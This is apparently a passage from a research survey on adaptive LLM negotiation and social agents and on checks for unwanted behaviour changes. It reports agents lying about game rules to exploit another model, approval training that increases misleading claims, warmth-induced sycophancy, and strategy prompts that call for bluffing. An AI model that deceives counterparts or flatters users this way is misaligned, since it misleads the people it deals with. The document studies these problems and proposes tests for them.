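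Rather than averaging past moves, an agent can try to identify the rule behind them. In the method of Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, GPT-4o writes several hypotheses about the counterpart, such as "it copies my last move", and uses each one to predict what comes next. A correct prediction counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The hypothesis's score then becomes

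old score + 0.3 × (result − old score),

and the agent trusts hypotheses that score at least 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to get there.

This lets the agent detect a change quickly. If a score is close to 1, a single wrong prediction lowers it to about 0.4, and the agent stops relying on that hypothesis. But the same happens when the counterpart breaks its rule only once. If the counterpart follows its rule only 80% of the time, even the correct hypothesis averages a score of 0.6, so the agent will often reject it.

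The agent also reviews each round by calculating how much more it could have earned against the counterpart's actual move. With this review it returned to cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, while a version without it stayed in mutual defection. The published formula doesn't explain the difference, because it holds the counterpart's move fixed and so always gives defection zero regret and counts cooperation as a mistake. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4o recognised the pattern when it reviewed the record.

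Plain GPT-4o did best against three of the six counterparts in the prisoner's dilemma, including both language models. The full method had a clearer advantage in rock-paper-scissors and in a game about dividing troops between battlefields. Each result is an average of only five runs, and most of the scripted counterparts followed one rule throughout. The proof that the method converges also assumes that the counterpart's behaviour doesn't change. There is therefore stronger evidence that the method can learn a counterpart's rule than that it can adapt when the rule changes.

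Another option is to look for lasting traits in the partner. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, a 2026 Amazon project by Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, an agent rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits after each interaction. Four traits, such as trustworthiness, concern warmth, and four, such as reliability, concern competence. The ratings and a short note of the evidence go into the agent's next prompt.

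They tested this with Qwen3-8B in 50-round games against scripted partners. In the stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing, the trait ratings cut the gap between the agent's payoff and the best possible payoff from 65% to 15%. The ratings helped most when the partner was inconsistent. But these partners cooperated with a fixed probability whatever the agent did, so the games tested whether the agent could recognise a partner's character, not whether it could handle a partner who reacts.

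The gains were much smaller in bargaining. Qwen's task score rose from 59.1 to 60.5 with its own ratings but fell to 55.7 with ratings from GPT-4o-mini, which tended to describe every partner favourably. A focus on stable traits can stop an agent from overreacting to one bad move, but Abdurahman and colleagues warn that it may also slow the agent's response to a sudden change. In some cases, however, the method helped the agent respond to one.

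An agent can also change its own strategy too readily. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests each proposed revision against saved versions of its counterparts' earlier strategies, and adopts it only if it beats the current strategy by a set margin under identical conditions. This agent made far fewer changes than one that learned by reflecting on its results, and it ended closer to equilibrium, the point at which neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the saved strategies are all from the past, the agent may reject a revision that suits the counterpart's latest behaviour.

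### Training a model to adapt

Training can also teach a model to adapt during use. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of the games were against another learning network and half were against simple players with randomly chosen rules. The networks were not given the type of player they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves.

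In a separate experiment, a network that had trained only against the simple players learned to identify a player's rule and find the best response within a single game, without any change to its weights. This is direct evidence that trained policies need not be rigid. A variety of counterparts was essential for cooperation, and networks that trained only with other learners, or that received a label identifying the counterpart, ended up defecting. The networks were small and the game had only two moves, so the result shows what is possible in principle rather than how a language model would negotiate.

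*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that language models from several families became less cooperative when they trained with copies of themselves. In one of the paper's games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each round, private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values the coins at 10 points each and which at 1. The players exchange messages, then say how many coins they want. If both always demand all ten, they get five each, and each player averages 27.5 points a round. If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each averages 50.

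After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. Rewarding each model for the two players' combined points made them cooperate, but also made them easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which trains on

own advantage + β × recent success × counterpart's advantage.

A move's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Recent success is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with later rounds counting more, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that conceding some coins has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and 1 for the counterpart, and that β is 1. If recent success is 0.5, the total is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so training makes the concession more likely. If recent success is −0.5, the total is −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7, so training makes it less likely.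 The agent therefore learns to be generous only while its own recent results are better than expected.

The table shows average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B in Trust-and-Split.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward for combined points | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

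The agent trained with Advantage Alignment lost some of the benefit of full cooperation but was much better protected. When a greedy counterpart began to cooperate again, the trained agent could do so too. Prompting an untrained model to play similarly worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the coin and item-sharing games. This is some evidence that training can add more than an instruction.

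Bergemann and colleagues suggest training the model against earlier versions of itself so that it doesn't learn the habits of one counterpart. Piche and colleagues found that this helped but wasn't enough. In the item-sharing game, Advantage Alignment scored 111 with earlier versions and 83 without them. Training against earlier versions without the Advantage Alignment term also scored 83, about what greedy agents earn.

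The method is also unreliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed text. Piche and colleagues used Qwen's settings for Olmo without tuning them, so better settings might help. Anyone using this approach will probably need to train several versions and test each one.

Competition can also change a counterpart's behaviour. In the simulated freight market of de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, a policy trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same customers. A policy of the same design trained alongside rivals avoided this drop, but it still did badly because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training.

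### When the counterpart learns to exploit the model

A set of prepared counterparts may miss a weakness that one trained to beat the policy would find. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which freezes the trained policy and trains a second agent to beat it. The second agent's success rate measures how exploitable the policy is. In the paper's experiments, a policy that had learned to play alone was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained with another player.

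Piche and colleagues ran this test on frozen GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. Their much smaller Qwen2.5-7B agent did badly at first but began to exploit GPT-OSS after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS accepted this. A new agent that trained against an Advantage Alignment model learned to cooperate instead, because cooperation earned more reward.

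A model that adapts well can still be exploited. Weis and colleagues froze one of their adaptive networks and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to use rewards and punishments to push the adaptive one into cooperating on unfair terms. When two networks with this skill trained together, they pushed each other into cooperating. A company with an adaptive negotiating agent may not get mutual cooperation, because customers or rival agents can keep learning across thousands of conversations while the company's model stays fixed.

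Continuing to update the model carries a similar risk. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) trains one agent alongside another that is still learning. The first agent updates its weights only after it has seen several of the other's updates, so it can learn how its behaviour affects what the other learns. According to Piche and colleagues, the result shows that such agents can steer others into exploitable positions. Frequent retraining on recent conversations would help a model keep up with honest changes in its counterparts' behaviour, but it could also let them influence what the model learns.

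### Fading over long conversations

A gain can also disappear while the counterpart stays the same. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and others that Llama-2-70B drifted within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that this may happen because the instructions at the start of the prompt have less influence as the conversation grows.

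The amount of drift depends on the model and the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found the most drift in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations were generally stable. But *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some of the 23 models it tested in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The two studies used different models, session lengths and measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The therapy finding is more of a concern for social tasks, because emotional support involves similar conversations.

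In ContextEcho, repeating the instruction reliably restored the original behaviour, but replacing the early part of a session with a summary did not. Repeating the instruction is an easy remedy for a hand-written prompt. ALSO already adds a strategy to the prompt at every turn, but it places the strategy in the character description, which may be far from the latest message.

In principle, fine-tuning should help with fading. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that as a conversation went on, models behaved less like their assigned character and more like the same model without one, especially when they were pursuing a goal. Fine-tuning changes the behaviour that the model falls back on, so a model that has learned to hold firm in a negotiation may continue to do so after the prompt has lost some of its influence.

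The evidence for this is suggestive. *Point of Order* (2025) compared fine-tuned and prompted models in long simulations of public meetings and measured how accurately a classifier could tell which character was speaking. The average change in accuracy between early and late turns was 0.080 for the fine-tuned models and 0.128 for the prompted ones. The change was smaller with fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons. If fine-tuning made no difference, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 12% of the time, even if the comparisons were all independent.

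*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to play a conversation partner, a student or a patient seeking counselling, using a judge's ratings of their consistency as the reward. It aims to prevent failures such as a depressed patient becoming cheerful after a single supportive message. This method could make simulated counterparts better for both training and testing. However, rewarding consistency could discourage realistic change, since a real patient may gradually feel better and a real buyer may be persuaded.

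### Switching the counterpart midway

If a method scores lower after the counterpart changes, the new counterpart may be tougher, the method may be slow to adapt, or the effect of its instructions may have weakened. A test for lasting gains has to separate these causes, and the following procedure does so for repeated negotiations.

1. Choose two counterparts that call for different behaviour, such as a lenient buyer and a firm one. Use the same model for both so that only their behaviour differs.
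2. Run 20 episodes, and replace the lenient buyer with the firm one after the tenth. Don't tell the agent.
3. Run separate series with the lenient buyer throughout and with the firm buyer throughout.
4. Repeat all of this with the plain model, with the order of the buyers reversed, and with the switch at different points.

Each method's access to the record should stay the same in every series. Adaptation within a conversation can be tested by making the switch halfway through a single episode instead, for example by changing the buyer's hidden instructions after turn 10 of 20.

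The series with the firm buyer throughout shows what the agent can earn once it knows that buyer. For each episode after the switch, the loss due to slow adaptation is this benchmark minus the agent's score. Recovery time is the number of episodes until the loss falls below a chosen margin and stays there. The sum of the losses is the total loss from the switch.

Both methods in the invented results below average 8 points in episodes 11 to 20 when they face the firm buyer throughout. In the runs where the counterpart changes, it changes after episode 10.

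| Agent | Episodes 9–10 | 11–12 | 13–14 | 15–16 | 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 14 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Method Y | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Plain model | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Method X drops by 11 points at the switch. The tougher buyer accounts for 6 of those points and slow adaptation for the other 5, and X recovers fully by episode 17. Method Y loses only 2 points at first but never recovers. Over the last ten episodes, X loses 18 points in total because of the switch and Y loses 20, so a test that stopped at episode 12 would wrongly rank Y above X.

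X was 5 points ahead of the plain model before the switch, then 2 behind, and finally 2 ahead. Over the ten episodes after the switch, its average lead was only 0.6 points. Most of its earlier advantage came from behaviour suited to the lenient buyer.

The test needs many repetitions. If payoffs have a standard deviation of about 5 points across negotiations, 200 series per condition give a standard error of 0.5 for the difference between two conditions at any single episode. A payoff that a program can calculate is best, because a judge might favour one buyer for the tone of its conversations.

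The series with the lenient buyer throughout tests whether the gains fade over time. If scores fall there too, the new buyer isn't the only cause. *SPASM* (2026) checks for drift more directly by asking the model fixed questions about its assigned character before each turn. The questions go to a separate copy with the same prompt and history, so they don't affect the conversation. Answers that differ more and more from the first ones are a sign of drift. A model may describe its role correctly but no longer act on it, so the tester should also look at its offers and concessions.

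Finally, the tester can keep the method fixed and either train the counterpart or search for prompts for it that lower the agent's payoff. If the counterpart's reward keeps rising while the agent's falls, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B, the agent has a weakness that real counterparts could discover. The tester should then read the transcripts to find the tactic that caused this, and include counterparts that use that tactic in the next round of training or prompt search.

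## Unwanted changes in behaviour and how to check for them

A method can keep its gain with every new counterpart and still make the model worse at something the score doesn't measure. Suppose a judge gives an honest sales pitch 0.60 and a pitch with an invented product feature 0.65, because it can't tell that the feature is invented. Training on those scores makes inventions more likely, and so does a selection mechanism that picks the higher-scoring pitch from a frozen model. The two approaches differ mainly in whether the unwanted behaviour comes from the changed weights or the selection mechanism, which affects how hard it is to find and remove.

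### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two versions of each message and chose one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the version most of them preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict their comments.

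GPT-4o then looked for misleading claims in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows the results of text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
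| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The clearest change is that Qwen's misleading social media posts rose from about 17 to 49. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. The evidence from sales is much weaker. Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Its social media posts became more accurate. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% for Qwen's posts, which look large partly because the starting rates were low. Their abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method.

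El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographics instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased again on average, but election disinformation did not. Training for approval can increase deception, but the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience. They did not train a comparison model on the messages that the audience rejected, which would have helped show whether the audience's preferences caused the change.

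The commercial gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. A company that tracked only sales would see an improvement.

### Warmth and false beliefs

Much of ALSO's gain on SOTOPIA came from friendlier conversations, so it matters whether friendliness has drawbacks. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

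| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several statistical models, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little. The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the test, so an increase of 7.4 points is large. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests mostly did not detect the problem. The only clear drop was 8.6 points for Llama-8B on the knowledge test MMLU.

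To check whether fine-tuning itself was the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, which suggests that the cause was warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models of about eight billion weights each on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table shows the changes in scores, averaged across the three models.

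| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 |
| School maths | −13.3 | −8.0 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between long chatbot conversations and short factual questions.

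Both findings could be right. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and all their models were small. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the cold style only on larger models, and a direct style may improve accuracy by itself. Training the same models on original, warm and cold replies would distinguish between these explanations.

The reply's evidence is also weaker on agreement with false beliefs. Before any training, its three models resisted the user's view in only 3.7% to 6.4% of cases, so their scores had almost no room to fall. In a second experiment, with training data closer to the test questions, uniformly warm training led to an average drop of 15 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Scores rose by 2 points when the tone varied with the type of question, so matching the tone to the task looks safer than making every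 answer warm.

### Wording in the reward and the prompt

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to agree too readily if the judge's instructions reward it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used a language model to write scoring guides for them. One guide rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with each guide and with an opposite version.

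The models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. With randomly chosen values, the direction varied, so a guide's wording matters more than whether it describes something kind. Anyone can read the guide before training starts.

Prompting a model to be warm can cause similar problems. When Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt instead of training, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent, but it still reached 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs. In the prompt, given in their 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, they told these two models to write like the user's closest friend and to change only their communication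 style. The prompt contains no instruction to agree with mistakes, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

The effect of a prompt also varies by model. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. It halved Llama-3.1-8B's score on medical reasoning but raised its maths score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content avoided most of the decline in GPT-4o-mini's performance.

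Even background information about the user can make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 frozen models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The training experiment used one small model, so this doesn't show that prompts are riskier than training. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 cases.

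### Losing other abilities

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities unrelated to the new task. A frozen model can't lose abilities this way, although a bad prompt can suppress one until someone removes the prompt.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than imitation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods at similar levels of success on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's replies on the new task from the original model's.

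An invented example shows why the two methods can move a model by different amounts. Suppose a task has two correct replies, A and B. The untrained model gives A 60% of the time, B 10% and a wrong reply 30%. Reinforcement learning can solve the task by dropping the wrong replies, which leaves A at 86% and B at 14%. Imitating a teacher who always writes B also solves it. One measure of the distance moved is the sum over replies of

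new probability × ln(new probability / old probability).

This is 0.36 for the first solution and 2.30 for the second. Imitation has moved the model much further for the same success rate.

Reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting than imitation mainly because it uses fresh examples from the model itself. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, could limit forgetting as well as GRPO did. Imitating outputs collected once from the model before fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new outputs as the model learned caused little or none, with accuracy at least comparable to ordinary imitation. Developers who prefer imitation can therefore get much of the benefit by collecting new outputs from the model between rounds of training.

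The results from SOTOPIA-π only partly fit this. Mistral-7B lost much more general knowledge after training only on its own conversations than after training on both its own and GPT-4's, although GPT-4's replies should have changed the model more.

A training method that causes less forgetting can still make a model worse if the reward is bad. In a preliminary run by Shi and colleagues, reinforcement learning for empathy made Qwen2.5-7B more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and less honest about its beliefs.

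### What ALSO's strategies ask for

Some of the risk with ALSO is visible in its published strategy texts. The text on outside alternatives tells the agent to imply that it has other offers or that its own offer won't last, without requiring either to be true. The text on self-presentation tells it to express concern about minor issues and hide its interest in major ones. Li and colleagues include deception among their examples of possible strategies, so these instructions are not just an accident of wording.

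A third text, the rational-choice strategy, asks for a calculation showing that the agent's proposal gives the counterpart the highest expected payoff. If the proposal is bad for the counterpart, the agent can follow this harmless-looking instruction only by misrepresenting the numbers. The strategy was one of the two that scored highest.

None of SOTOPIA's seven scores measures honesty directly. A judge might treat an obvious lie as a breach of social rules, but often can't tell from a transcript whether a seller who claims to have another buyer is lying. If bluffing earns slightly higher rewards, ALSO will select it more often, and training would likewise make it more common. Li and colleagues don't report how often their agents made false claims, so the texts show a risk rather than a measured harm.

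Removing the two openly misleading strategies would probably reduce performance only slightly, since neither was among the top two. The rational-choice text needs only an added condition that the calculation be accurate. The agent would still need testing afterwards, because a model can bluff without being told to.

### Removing a bad tactic

How easy a tactic is to remove depends on more than whether the weights are frozen.

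| Method | What a person can inspect | How to remove a bad tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | The full text | Edit the text |
| Strategy list, as in ALSO | Every strategy and a log of choices | Delete or rewrite one item |
| Free-text planner, as in EPO | Each strategy once the planner has written it | Block it during use, or retrain the planner |
| Numerical planner, as in DAT | The replies, but not the meaning of the numbers | Retrain the planner |
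| Best-of-N or simulation | The drafts and their scores | Reject misleading drafts before choosing |
| Fine-tuned model | The training examples and the reward, but not the learned habit | Find it by testing, then train again |

Best-of-N can favour a misleading tactic even when it isn't in the instructions, which may partly explain why selection lowered factual accuracy in the persuasion experiments. Checking each draft can prevent this if the checker has the relevant facts.

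Adding "be truthful" to a trained model's prompt may not be enough to correct its behaviour, since El and Zou's models already had such an instruction. Switching off a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly, but removes the useful effects of training along with the unwanted ones. Further training could remove only the unwanted effects, but may cause new changes that also need testing.

### Checks before and after

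These checks should use the same questions, scenarios and settings before and after the change. For a frozen model, the second check should include the complete prompt, selection mechanism or planner.

| Check | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Give the agent a list of facts and count claims that contradict it or go beyond it | Invented features, false deadlines and imaginary rival offers |
| Ask factual questions plainly, then with sadness, a false belief or both | Errors that appear only when the user is upset or mistaken |
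| Include users whose beliefs are correct | A model that has learned to disagree with everyone |
| Test knowledge, maths, instruction-following and refusals | Lost abilities or weaker safeguards |
| Record the counterpart's result as well as the agent's | Gains that come at the counterpart's expense |
| Compare with neutral training replies, or with randomly chosen strategies | Whether the social goal caused the change or the procedure did |
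| Have people read a sample of high-scoring conversations | Tactics that the judge rewards by mistake |

Rare behaviour takes many tests to measure. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in misleading messages from 1.0% to 1.5% requires about 7,700 messages from each version. Even if 300 messages contain no false claims, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. Testing is more efficient if it includes scenarios where lying would help, such as one where a seller has no other offers and the buyer asks whether anyone else is interested.
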